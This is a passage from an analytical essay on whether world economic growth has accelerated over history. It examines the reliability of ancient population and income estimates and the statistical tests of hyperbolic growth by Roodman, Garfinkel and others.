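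This defence weakens the trend as an explanation, because a trend that could have produced an industrial revolution in Song China or in the year 2300 explains little about why it happened when it did. Historians can therefore be right about the causes without contradicting the trend. The disagreement is then over whether growth would eventually have taken off without Britain's particular advantages.

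### A model that combines both views

In "Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?" (2001), Jones gives a qualified yes. His model keeps Kremer's feedback between population and ideas, but the number of ideas also depends on the share of output that goes to inventors. He uses this share to measure property rights and other institutions that reward innovation.

With that share held constant, the model still produces thousands of years of slow growth followed by an industrial revolution. To match the population estimates exactly, Jones let the share vary and added temporary falls in productivity for periods of war or disease. The number of new ideas per year then rises about 110,000-fold from the model's earliest period, which starts in 25,000 BCE, to the twentieth century. Population growth multiplies it by 108, the use of old ideas to find new ones by 4, and better rewards for inventors by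 245. If the rewards had stayed at their nineteenth-century level, the rapid rise in living standards would have come more than 300 years later.

Jones derived the factor of 245 without measuring institutions directly. He assumed that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century and worked out the earlier shares from population growth, so anything else that raised population, such as American crops, can appear as better property rights. His method gives inventors a share of zero in the seventeenth century, because world population grew slowly in a period of destructive wars. Yet Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity began to grow in that century.

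The model can explain why earlier surges faded. When a society stops rewarding inventors, few new ideas appear and population growth erodes the gains in income. Good institutions also produce more ideas when the world has more people. In Jones's equation, the same share of people working on ideas would find about 2.5 times as many in 1800, when the world had 900 million people, as in 1000, when it had 265 million. Song China's institutions could have been as good as Britain's and still have produced too few ideas for incomes to keep rising as the population grew.

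## Where the ancient figures come from and how wrong they may be

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman disagree about how growth works, but they share most of their ancient population figures. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman used a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. For later dates, Roodman (up to 1400) and Kremer (up to 1900) used the *Atlas of World Population History* by McEvedy and Jones (1978). Hanson used the atlas indirectly, through De Long. An error in the atlas therefore affects all three analyses.

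### Population before farming

Deevey estimated ancient populations by multiplying the area that people inhabited by an assumed density. Roodman reports that for 300,000 BCE Deevey used 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about one million people. Deevey assumed that both area and density rose over time, so the growth in his series before farming is also assumed.

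McEvedy and Jones reached their estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE in a similar way, starting from the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat, and meat-eaters need far more land because most of the energy in plants is lost before it reaches them. McEvedy and Jones therefore assumed one *Homo erectus* per ten square kilometres. If a quarter of its range of 68 million square kilometres was habitable, there were 1.7 million of them. Later humans roughly doubled their territory by settling the far north, Australia and the Americas. This expansion and a warmer climate brought the total to nearly 4 million.

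The density fits what is known of Aboriginal Australians, who lived by hunting and gathering until modern times. But the density and the habitable share could each be wrong by a factor of two, which helps explain the tenfold spread in published estimates for 10,000 BCE.

Hanson distrusted Deevey's figures and instead used Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BCE. Roodman found an apparent error in that estimate. Weiss assumed an area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, which give 9.7 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily agreed that the paper probably contained an error. If there were 9.7 million people in 750,000 BCE, the population would have had to fall by more than half before farming began, and Hanson's hunting mode would show no growth over that period.

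### One paragraph behind thousands of years

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. The best match is a paragraph in the atlas's last chapter that describes growth in round percentages. The table compares these percentages with Kremer's data.

| Period | Growth according to the atlas | Kremer's population, in millions | Growth in Kremer's data |
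|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 to 4000 BCE | nearly 50% | 5 to 7 | 40% |
| 4000 to 3000 BCE | about 100% | 7 to 14 | 100% |
| 3000 to 2000 BCE | about 100% | 14 to 27 | 93% |
| 2000 to 1000 BCE | about 100% | 27 to 50 | 85% |
| 1000 to 500 BCE | doubling in 500 years | 50 to 100 | 100% |
| 500 BCE to 1 CE | 70% | 100 to 170 | 70% |
| 1 to 200 CE | 12% | 170 to 190 | 12% |

Population growth in these figures rises from about 0.03% a year in the fifth millennium BCE to 0.14% after 1000 BCE, then falls. McEvedy and Jones attributed the rise to farming and then iron, and the fall to societies reaching the limits of their technology. They described the details, but not the overall picture, as open to dispute. The figures therefore reflect two historians' judgement of how fast population must have grown, and a statistical test that uses them is partly a test of that judgement.

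McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They thought common sense usually narrows an ancient population to within a factor of ten. Their country graphs begin only in 400 BCE. According to Kremer, the totals after 200 BCE are sums of regional estimates based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while earlier totals are based on archaeology and anthropology.

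Kremer considered whether the atlas might have built his own theory into the data. He concluded that it implicitly used a different model, in which population rises after a major invention and then levels off. He also pointed out that filling gaps with exponential curves would weaken the evidence for his theory by making growth look constant. This is a fair answer to the charge that the figures were designed to show acceleration, but it doesn't make them evidence about the path of growth between 5000 and 500 BCE.

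### 170 million or 300 million in 1 CE

The figure for 1 CE matters most. McEvedy and Jones chose 170 million people. They acknowledged that five other estimates, collected by the demographer John Durand, ranged from 256 million to 300 million or more, and that their own fell outside the range Durand considered reasonable.

They gave two reasons for choosing 170 million. The first was their study of the Roman world, where they thought the case against high figures was very strong. The second was that they took steady growth as the natural starting assumption, and 170 million fits a rising curve better. If there had been 300 million people in 1 CE and a similar number in 1000, population would not have grown for a thousand years.

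The second reason is circular if researchers then use the figure to test how population grew. Constant growth from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 265 million in 1000 CE would give a population of about 181 million in 1 CE, very close to the figure they chose. McEvedy and Jones suspected that Deevey had read his even lower estimate of 133 million off a curve in the same way.

Their Roman argument deserves more weight, but specialists still disagree about Rome's population. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, though all start from the surviving census figures. Much of the dispute is about whether the census counted all citizens or only adult men. The atlas puts the empire's population at 46 million at its peak in 200 CE. If the true number was twice as large,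 and the error was similar two centuries earlier, the world total for 1 CE rises to about 215 million, not far below the 231 million at which growth would no longer speed up after 1 CE.

Book and Sword adds that population estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. The atlas's figure is 14 million, about 3% of its world total for 1500. Adding 50 million people would raise that total by 12%. If the figure for 1 CE stayed the same, it would also raise population growth from 1 to 1500 by nearly 0.01 percentage points a year. But the Americas may also have had more people in 1 CE than the atlas estimates, which would cancel part of the effect.

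### Why agreement between sources is weak evidence

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date, but the disagreement is larger at some dates. An estimate of 300 million for 1 CE is 76% above the atlas figure, and De Long found one estimate for around 5000 BCE that was eight times as high as the others.

Where the sources do agree, they have often copied one another. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, traced several of these links:

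- Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500.
- McEvedy and Jones in turn leaned on estimates made decades earlier, especially by the historian Josiah Russell in 1948.
- The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci used Biraben's figures for early dates. Biraben had collected published figures for each country, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past.
- Durand graded the estimates of the economist Colin Clark from A to D. Most received a D, which meant that they rested on assumed growth rates and not on data for the place and time.

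Copying removes the usual benefit of having several estimates. If five researchers independently estimate a population and each has a typical error of 50%, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 22%. If four of them copy the fifth, all five estimates agree, but their average still has a typical error of 50%.

The HYDE database, built for climate modelling, gives wider margins. Roodman reports the uncertainty in its population figures as 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE. The database's published description, which Newberry quotes, gives 95% for 10,000 BCE and 50% for 850 CE. A 75% margin on 170 million people in 1 CE gives a range of 43 to 298 million, just short of the usual rival estimate of 300 million.

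HYDE's compilers based these margins partly on published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and attached no probabilities to them. They also gave a second set of margins twice as wide, which would allow a negative population in 1 CE. The percentages are best read as a rough scale of confidence. Newberry found HYDE's early population data almost identical to those in the atlas, so HYDE is not an independent check on the central figures.

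Uncertainty about population lasted into modern times. Garfinkel recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

### How De Long and Maddison estimated ancient incomes

Calculating world product also requires income per person. Maddison estimated average world income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, and put subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 dollars. Roodman used $400 for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates.

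Some of the regional figures behind Maddison's averages are also assumptions. In *The World Economy*, published by the OECD, Maddison assumed that income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820. He assumed an income per person of $400 for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

De Long inferred income from population growth, which is faster in a Malthusian economy when people have more to eat. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each additional percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. His published incomes, without the adjustment for new goods, fit the formula

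income per person = $340 + $1,165 × yearly population growth in percent

For 1 CE, De Long's smoothed population growth is 0.055% a year, which adds $64 and gives an income of $404. For 1500, it is 0.148%, which adds $172 and gives $512. Both incomes match his table. Population growth is the formula's only input before 1800, so his ancient incomes contain no other information about antiquity, and any error in the population figures carries over into income. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), De Long wrote that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring near-subsistence incomes from slow population growth.

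Roodman mainly objects that the relationship comes from the period when the world was leaving the Malthusian economy, and may not hold for the Malthusian millennia before that. He also found problems in the calculation. Several incomes in De Long's modern sample were estimates used to fill gaps. De Long matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over only the next five. His smoothing gave the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE as much weight as the two centuries on either side.

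Roodman added that De Long's method poorly predicted the estimates Maddison later published. This is weaker evidence against the method, because Maddison's ancient figures are also largely guesses.

Roodman also rejected De Long's fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods. De Long based it on models in which real output equals purchasing power multiplied by the number of available goods, and assumed that this number had quadrupled since 1800. Roodman replied that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. He couldn't measure those gains, so he made no adjustment for any period. Newberry also doubted the adjustment. De Long had written that he would be extremely unhappy if he could buy only goods that existed before 1800, but Newberry argued that someone who grew up in 1800 would not miss the newer goods.

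The adjustment scales all incomes before 1800 by the same factor, so it leaves the ancient baseline unchanged. AI Impacts used the series without this adjustment.

Roodman's and De Long's estimates of how world income per person changed between 1300 and 1400 come from assumptions about population, not measurements. Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population between Maddison's dates, so his figure falls from $551 to $541, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. De Long's formula raises income by 44% over the same century because population was about to recover.

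### Clark's attack on Maddison

Greg Clark's 2009 review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy* (*A. Maddison*, Connections) called all the book's numbers for the years before 1820 "fictions" with no empirical basis. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* quotes his comparison of them to the holy relics that medieval pedlars sold to cathedrals, which gained prestige from owning them.

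Clark had a stake in this dispute, because he believes that average living standards did not rise between the Stone Age and 1800, whereas Maddison's figures show a slow rise after 1000. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, complained that Clark dismissed Maddison's painstaking work because it conflicted with Malthusian logic. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called Clark's own graph of income since 1000 BCE "largely made up".

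Clark is right that Maddison's figures for antiquity are mostly conjecture, but accepting his criticism changes the estimated ancient growth rate very little. If income per person stayed flat, world product grew at the same rate as population. Maddison's figures for 1 to 1500 imply growth only 0.013 percentage points a year faster than that.

After Maddison's death, the Maddison Project continued his work and replaced some of the guesses with estimates from new historical research. Its 2023 dataset covers 169 countries, according to Our World in Data. Equitable Growth quotes the economic historian Emanuele Felice on new figures for the Near East and the Roman world, which include an estimate of about $700 a year for income in the Roman Empire. An estimate for ancient Mesopotamia is $600, but the project left it out of the dataset.

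Better figures for individual countries have not produced a better world average for antiquity. Roodman used the project's revisions for Western Europe but had to keep Maddison's older figures for the world. When Newberry added up the project's regional figures, world income appeared to jump around 1250 and then decline until about 1700, probably because the set of regions with estimates changed.

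Skeletons provide a more independent check. De Long's 2014 comments draw on work by the economist Richard Steckel, who related height to income among people alive today. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches, compared with 69 inches both before farming and now. Heights show no consistent trend between the start of farming and industrialization. Height measures income only loosely, because disease and workload also affect it, but a lasting doubling of food consumption should have made people at least somewhat taller.

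The skeletal evidence is useful because the usual idea of subsistence covers a wide range of incomes. A Hoover Institution paper describes the view that incomes in all traditional farming societies stayed between $400 and $800 a year. Average world income could have doubled between 1 and 1500 within that range, adding 0.046 percentage points to yearly output growth, about as much as population growth did. The skeletons make such a large, lasting rise unlikely.

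### Radiocarbon dates as a measure of population

Archaeologists can estimate population from radiocarbon dates without relying on earlier historians. Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, while they live. After they die, the amount halves about every 5,700 years, so what is left in charcoal, bone or seeds shows roughly how old they are. Archaeologists add up the dates of many remains from a region, spreading each date over its margin of error, and assume that centuries with more dated remains had more people.

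In the regional studies Garfinkel examined, population often surged in one millennium between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The researchers usually attributed the surge to the start of intensive farming. Christiano noticed that many of the regions had farmed for some time before the surge, and suspected that the researchers had used the surge itself to date the start of "intensive" farming, but Garfinkel didn't know whether they had.

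Regions can surge while the world as a whole grows slowly. Suppose five equally large regions each grew tenfold in a single millennium, one after another between 6000 and 1000 BCE, and were otherwise stable. Each would grow 0.23% a year during its surge, but the world would average only 0.046% a year over the five thousand years. Christiano thought the radiocarbon record might be consistent with population doubling about every 2,000 years before 1 CE, and the atlas figures imply doubling about every 1,850 years.

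Radiocarbon data are much less reliable for measuring such slow growth. Older remains have had more time to rot or wash away, and this loss creates the appearance of growth:

apparent growth rate = true growth rate + yearly rate of loss

If 0.01% of the surviving remains disappear each year, a constant population seems to grow by 0.01% a year. That is about a quarter of the estimated growth rate before 1 CE. Archaeologists can correct for the loss, but a small error in the correction would still distort such a low growth rate.

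Changes in how people live are harder to correct for. Farmers who build houses, store grain and burn more wood may leave more datable remains per person than hunter-gatherers do, so the start of farming could look like a population surge even if the number of people stayed the same. Christiano expected not to trust the method for periods of such change. Natural variation in atmospheric carbon-14 can also bunch dates into false peaks, and excavators don't sample every period equally.

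Garfinkel estimated about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost completely uninformative about how growth accelerated. Newberry concluded that archaeological evidence can support estimates for particular regions and times, but is too patchy to estimate world population over many millennia. The archaeological evidence currently supports the claim that growth was uneven better than it supports any particular baseline.

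### What genes measure

Geneticists estimate the size of past populations from the genetic variety in people alive today. A small population loses genetic variety quickly, because chance determines which genes pass to the next generation. Geneticists use the variety that remains to calculate an effective population size, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would have lost variety at the same rate.

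The effective population size is usually far below the number of people alive. It leaves out groups that have no living descendants, and it falls when a few people have most of the children. Generations with small populations also lower it disproportionately, because the effective size over many generations is a harmonic mean. If a population has a million breeding members for nine generations and 10,000 for one, its average size is about 900,000, but its effective size is about 92,000.

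Confusing the breeding population with the total population can distort a growth rate. BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* describes a calculation that draws a single exponential curve from 10,000 individuals some two million years ago to 6 million at the start of farming. The first number is a breeding population inferred from genetic evidence of a bottleneck, and the second is an estimated headcount. If the total population two million years ago was ten times the breeding population, the growth rate is more than a third lower. Hanson's earliest population figure has the same weakness, and Roodman rejected it for that reason.

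Genetic data may be more useful for comparing growth rates than for estimating population sizes. Newberry cites a 2011 study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, who found that population grew five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. This is evidence that growth sped up when farming began, but it doesn't help much in judging whether growth kept accelerating among farmers.

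### A defensible range for the ancient baseline

The published estimates still rule out many growth rates, because even a large error changes the yearly rate little when spread over thousands of years. The table gives reasonable ranges for yearly growth of world product and the acceleration ratios they imply, given twentieth-century growth of 2.8%.

| Period | Low | Central | High | Acceleration ratio |
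|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 47 to 93 |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 35 to 140 |

For the period before 1 CE, the low rate is based on an assumed rise in population from 10 million to 170 million, with no growth in income. The high rate is based on an assumed rise from 1 million to 300 million, with income growing from $400 to Maddison's $467. The central rate is based on an assumed rise from 4 million to about 230 million, which is midway between the atlas figure and the usual rival estimates.

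The low rate for 1 to 1500 is based on the population growing from 300 million to 425 million while incomes stayed flat. The high rate is based on Roodman's figures, which combine a population of 168 million in 1 CE with the largest rise in income of any series here. The range excludes the highest published population estimate for 1 CE, 400 million, which is far above most others.

The start date can matter as much as the population estimates. *How many people have ever lived on earth?* (1995) gives growth of 0.051% a year before 1 CE, based on a rise from 5 million people in 8000 BCE to 300 million. If the population had instead been 5 million in 10,000 BCE, the rate would be 0.041%.

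The familiar figure of 0.1% a year is an average for 1 to 1700 CE, and it is above both ranges because it includes the faster growth after 1500. Newberry also gives 0.1% as typical for farming populations, but it can't be the average since farming began. At that rate, population would have grown about 22,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

The two standard series have growth rates near the top of the range for 1 to 1500. World product grows 0.083% a year in Roodman's figures and 0.077% in De Long's. These rates are high largely because both series start from the atlas's low population for 1 CE.

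The growth rates before and after 1 CE are also linked, since both use the population in that year. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE, world product grew about 0.04% a year before 1 CE and 0.06% to 0.08% a year afterwards. If the population in 1 CE was instead 300 million, the rates were about 0.045% before and 0.02% to 0.04% afterwards.

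## What happens to the trend when the early data are changed

Garfinkel and Roodman both tested how far the accelerating trend depends on these doubtful early figures. Their results differ, but can both be right because the two asked different questions. Garfinkel asked whether growth was already speeding up before industrialization, and found no clear acceleration in world population until about 1750. Roodman asked whether growth has sped up over the whole record. When he changed the early figures by large factors, his estimate of the scale exponent B stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6.

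### Adding the data one period at a time

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel described fitting the growth equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards and estimating B again each time he added a later period. B was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) but excludes strict hyperbolic growth (B = 1).

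That regression counted every period equally, whether it lasted a century or five millennia. When Garfinkel weighted each period by its length, B was clearly above zero for most end dates. But this result came mainly from one observation, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again not clearly above zero until the end date reached around the Industrial Revolution.

The first observation matters so much because it covers a long period of very slow growth. In the atlas figures, population rose only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, or 0.0045% a year, and then grew more than seven times as fast over the next thousand years. The first period is one of 23 in Roodman's table between 10,000 BCE and 1700, but it covers 43% of the years.

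The 1.7-fold acceleration after 1 CE in Roodman's population figures depends on the same five thousand years. If the comparison starts in 5000 BCE, growth slows slightly, from 0.070% a year before 1 CE to 0.064% a year between 1 CE and 1500. Here too, a single jump when farming spread would explain the pattern as well as a continuous trend.

Garfinkel also fitted curves directly to the population figures. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola with B = 1. When he included the data for 10,000 BCE, both fitted about equally badly. He put little weight on any of these results because he considered many of the figures close to armchair guesses.

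### Changing all the early figures at once

Roodman used the HYDE database's error margins to test his preferred fit. In one test he multiplied world product at each date by e^h, and in another by e^(−h), where h is HYDE's margin for that date, written as a fraction. Multiplying by e^h raises output by a factor of 2.7 in 10,000 BCE and 2.1 in 1 CE, but hardly changes modern output.

| Early figures | B | Median year of infinite output |
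|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Unchanged | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Raised | 0.62 | 2043 |

B changes mainly because the total rise in output changes. With the early figures raised, output doubles about 14 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019 instead of 15.5 times. The growth rate still rises by about as much overall, so it rises more with each doubling.

The date at which the fitted trend reaches infinity barely moves because it depends mostly on modern growth. The formula for the wait until that date implies current growth of 6.5% to 6.8% a year in all three fits. Output actually grew 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, and changing the ancient figures does not remove that mismatch.

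Recent data affect the forecast much more than the early figures do. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, B was 0.595 and the median year for infinite output was 2031. Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 therefore moved the median 16 years later, at least four times the shift from either change to the early figures.

Roodman also fitted the model to De Long's series, using data through 2000. B fell from 0.595 to 0.517, but the median projected year of infinite output became earlier, moving from 2031 to 2022. A lower B normally postpones infinity, so the fit to De Long's series must imply faster growth in 2000, at nearly 9% a year instead of about 5.4%. This may be because De Long adjusts for new goods, which raises modern growth.

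These checks leave out the kind of error that matters most before 1500. Roodman moved all the early figures in the same direction, so the errors at neighbouring dates largely cancelled. The next table compares his changes with an error in the 1 CE figure alone.

| Change to Roodman's world product | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
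|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039% | 0.083% | 2.1 |
| All early figures lowered | 0.041% | 0.113% | 2.7 |
| All early figures raised | 0.036% | 0.054% | 1.5 |
| Only 1 CE raised, by the same factor of 2.1 | 0.046% | 0.033% | 0.7 |

Growth accelerates after 1 CE under both of Roodman's changes but slows under the change in the last row. If incomes are unchanged, that row implies about 356 million people in 1 CE, which is high but within the published range. Such an error would probably change Roodman's overall B very little, because it affects one date out of 36 and leaves the modern rise intact. A stable B over the whole record is therefore weak evidence that growth accelerated among farmers.

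### Starting a million years ago

Roodman fitted his model to four versions of the data. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE, and each pair has one version with annual data after 1950 and one with an observation every ten years.

| First observation | Data after 1950 | B | Median year of infinite output | Chance of never taking off | Output at the start | Break-even output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
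| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% | $50 million | $77 million |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% | $50 million | $45 million |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | almost 0% | $1.6 billion | $69 million |

Adding the three observations before 10,000 BCE makes the median year 6 or 13 years earlier. Switching from ten-yearly to annual data after 1950 makes it 19 or 26 years later. AI Impacts likewise reported that its conclusions from De Long's series did not seem sensitive to the disputed population estimates before 10,000 BCE.

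The chance of never taking off changes far more, rising from almost zero to 61% with ten-yearly data and from 15% to 98% with annual data. The reason is in the last column, which shows break-even output, the level at which growth just offsets the model's steady losses. An economy that starts below this level will probably shrink, and in the first row output starts at $50 million, while break-even output is $77 million.

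But these chances refer to different starting points. The 98% applies to the tiny population of a million years ago. If the same fitted model starts from the $1.6 billion of 10,000 BCE, Roodman's formula gives an effectively zero chance of failure. The middle two estimates are also uncertain, with standard errors of more than 50 percentage points.

Roodman offered two explanations for why the model made humanity's success so unlikely. The model could be roughly right and humanity lucky, as it would have to be for anyone to be around to write about growth. Or the model could be badly incomplete, which he thought it surely was.

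### How a single jump can look like a trend

Garfinkel's main objection to fits that include modern data is that they can't distinguish a trend from a single jump. He gave the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows 2% a year. A regression on that history finds B clearly above zero, because the population is larger in the period when it grows faster.

In a variant with slight early growth, suppose output grows 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and 2% a year for the next three centuries. The growth rate rises 40-fold, and output at the midpoint of the second period is about 374 times output at the midpoint of the first. The two-point estimate of B is ln(40)/ln(374), or 0.62, which is close to Roodman's 0.55 even though B is zero within each period.

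Roodman replied that the example ignores the errors a wrong model produces. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any values. A regression assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to one another, so a run of errors in the same direction is a sign that the model has the wrong shape. In the example above, a curve with B = 0.62 gives growth of only 0.3% in 1700, which is far too slow, and 13% by 2000, which is far too fast.

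This is a good reply, but Roodman's own fit shows a similar pattern, with output above the model's predictions during industrialization and below them since 1960. In his preferred fit, a test of whether the errors are independent gives a p-value of 0.007, so a pattern this strong would be very unlikely if the model were right. A step change would produce such errors, but so could other things, such as the fall in birth rates since the 1960s.

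Roodman's formal test also doesn't settle this dispute. It decisively rejects constant exponential growth since 10,000 BCE, but Garfinkel, Hanson and Christiano all agree that growth has sped up. To favour the trend over a single jump, Roodman would have to fit a model with a jump to the same data and show that this model fits worse.

### A break around 1700

Two recent studies of population do find a break. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* fits one curve to the years before 1700 and a faster one to the years after. The early curve follows the equation

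growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + population / N)

where T is 2,800 years and N is 390 million people. When population is small, growth is almost constant at 0.036% a year. As population approaches N, growth speeds up. The local value of B therefore rises from about 0.01 in 10,000 BCE to 0.6 around 1700.

The faster curve begins in 1693, when population growth jumps from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. If the early curve had continued, the world would have about 800 million people today. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) tracks the relative growth rate of population and dates the start of the industrial change to almost the same time, 1680–1690.

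These results support a mixture of the readings, with slow acceleration among farmers followed by a break. But the early curve uses HYDE's population figures, which are nearly the same as the atlas's, so it depends on the same guesses. The sharpness of the break may also be partly due to the unusually slow seventeenth century. In Roodman's table, population grows 0.24% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.08% in the seventeenth and 0.46% from 1700 to 1820. By contrast, Nielsen's straight line from 1400 to 1950 has no break at this date.

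### Is the hypothesis B = 1 or B above 0?

Garfinkel's regression is strong evidence against Kremer's B of about 1, but not against Roodman's estimate. Roodman estimates B at 0.56 for population since 10,000 BCE, and his range of roughly 0.42 to 0.69 overlaps with Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5.

Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection on this point and explained that he had mostly tested the atlas figures against B above 0 and the radiocarbon graphs against B = 1. He then proposed that, if the trend is real and the data are accurate, an estimate for 5000 BCE to 1700 with realistic random shocks should not be clearly below 0.5. His own interval, from data that start earlier, ends almost exactly at 0.5, so it is unclear whether the trend meets this standard.

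Kremer's theory can also be consistent with a lower B. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, B depends on land's share of output. Kremer used a share of one-third, which gives a B of 0.67, above Garfinkel's interval. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated a share of 0.54 for England before the Industrial Revolution, which gives a B of 0.46, inside the interval.

Garfinkel wanted to test Kremer's explanation, which predicts rising growth long before industry, so he looked for that rise in the early data. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, and leaving out the modern figures would have discarded useful information. He preferred world product to population because he thought it better indicated the capacity for innovation. He also disputed that only early data can test the theory, since economists such as Paul Romer had developed it to explain modern growth.

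### Counting evidence by years or by doublings

Another participant in the discussion traced part of the disagreement to assumptions about when growth is likely to speed up. Every year of history deserves the same weight if an acceleration is equally likely in any year. But if it is equally likely in any doubling of output, recent centuries deserve more weight because they contain more doublings.

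The next table divides the twelve thousand years to 2019 in three ways, using Roodman's preferred series.

| Period | Share of years | Share of observations | Share of doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 42% | 3% | 2% |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 42% | 20% | 34% |
| 1 to 1700 | 14% | 43% | 15% |
| 1700 to 2019 | 3% | 34% | 49% |

The period that made B positive in Garfinkel's weighted regression has 42% of the years but only 2% of the doublings, so someone who counts doublings rather than years can largely ignore it. They can also give little weight to the lack of clear acceleration from 1 to 1500, because output doubled less than twice in that time.

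Christiano wanted to check whether growth speeds up after a few doublings, so he weighed periods by how many doublings they contain. He treated the time before 10,000 BCE, the years from then to 1500, and the five centuries since as about equally informative. In Roodman's figures, these periods contain 5.0, 7.4 and 7.1 doublings, respectively.

The choice also depends on how random shocks work. If shocks are the same size every year, a long period averages out more of them and deserves more weight. But in Roodman's equation, the variance of a year's shocks is proportional to that year's growth rate, so the total variance over one doubling is the same whether the doubling takes two thousand years or twenty. With his fitted values, shocks typically move output by about a third over one doubling.

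Modern data don't support that assumption. The fitted values imply that yearly growth should vary by about 5 percentage points around 1950 and 10 points by 2019. In Roodman's table, growth in world product was between −0.7% and 7.3% in every year from 1951 to 2019. If chance affects modern growth so little, the lack of acceleration since 1960, while output doubled three times, is stronger evidence against the trend than his model implies.

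Counting by doublings doesn't clearly favour an accelerating trend. It puts about half the weight on the years after 1700. A one-off transition also predicts faster growth in the first part of that period, and it fits the steadier growth since 1960 better.

### A test that would separate the three readings

The most useful test would cover only farming societies from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. The spread of farming before then could produce a jump, and all three readings predict faster growth after 1500. Within this period, an accelerating trend predicts a B well above zero, while growth modes and a one-off transition both predict a value near zero.

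Roodman's table gives world population as 5 million in 5000 BCE and 438 million in 1500. The next table shows two smooth paths between those figures.

| Date | Constant growth | B = 0.5 | Roodman's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 20 million | 10 million | 14 million |
| 1000 BCE | 78 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| 1 CE | 156 million | 51 million | 168 million |
| 1000 CE | 310 million | 162 million | 265 million |

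The paths differ threefold in 1000 BCE and in 1 CE, so even rough population estimates could help distinguish them. The estimate for 1 CE is close to the constant-growth path, but McEvedy and Jones chose it partly because they expected growth to be steady. A fair test needs estimates that don't assume steady growth, and they would have to be accurate to well within a factor of two for the population in 1 CE relative to 5000 BCE and 1500. Random shocks would make the paths even harder to tell apart, so separate records from several regions would be more useful than one world total.

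China's population series is the best candidate for evidence that can stand on its own. Christiano thought it was the only data set in Garfinkel's document that could, though he expected Roodman's model to fit it better than joined exponentials would. Regional radiocarbon records would add more cases if archaeologists could correct for changes in how people lived. When Garfinkel published his work in 2020, another researcher, Alex Lintz, was analysing those records more rigorously.

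A value of B near zero would count against the trend, but it wouldn't show whether growth modes or a one-off transition is right. Growth modes require a fairly steady average rate throughout the farming era and a much slower one before it. Garfinkel's version of the one-off transition allows surges and collapses with no characteristic rate. Telling them apart would require regional records long enough to include several surges, and an estimate of growth before farming. Christiano accepted that zero rather than slow growth in the hunting era would undermine continuous acceleration, but he expected the data from 100,000 to 10,000 years ago to be far too noisy to show zero growth.

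The statistical comparison also has to treat the models equally. Each needs its own realistic random shocks and a penalty for extra parameters, and each should predict data not used to fit it. Roodman has such a model for the accelerating trend, but he was still looking for an elegant way to simulate random growth that speeds up in episodes.

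## Tests that count doublings of world product

Some forecasters measure how long world product takes to double instead of fitting a growth model. In De Long's series, output grew 0.47% a year between 1300 and 1350, eleven times its average rate over the previous thirteen centuries. Someone who took a tenfold acceleration as the sign of a new era would have declared one around the time of the Black Death. But output rose only 26% in those fifty years, about a third of a doubling, and much of that rise may come from the way De Long inferred incomes.

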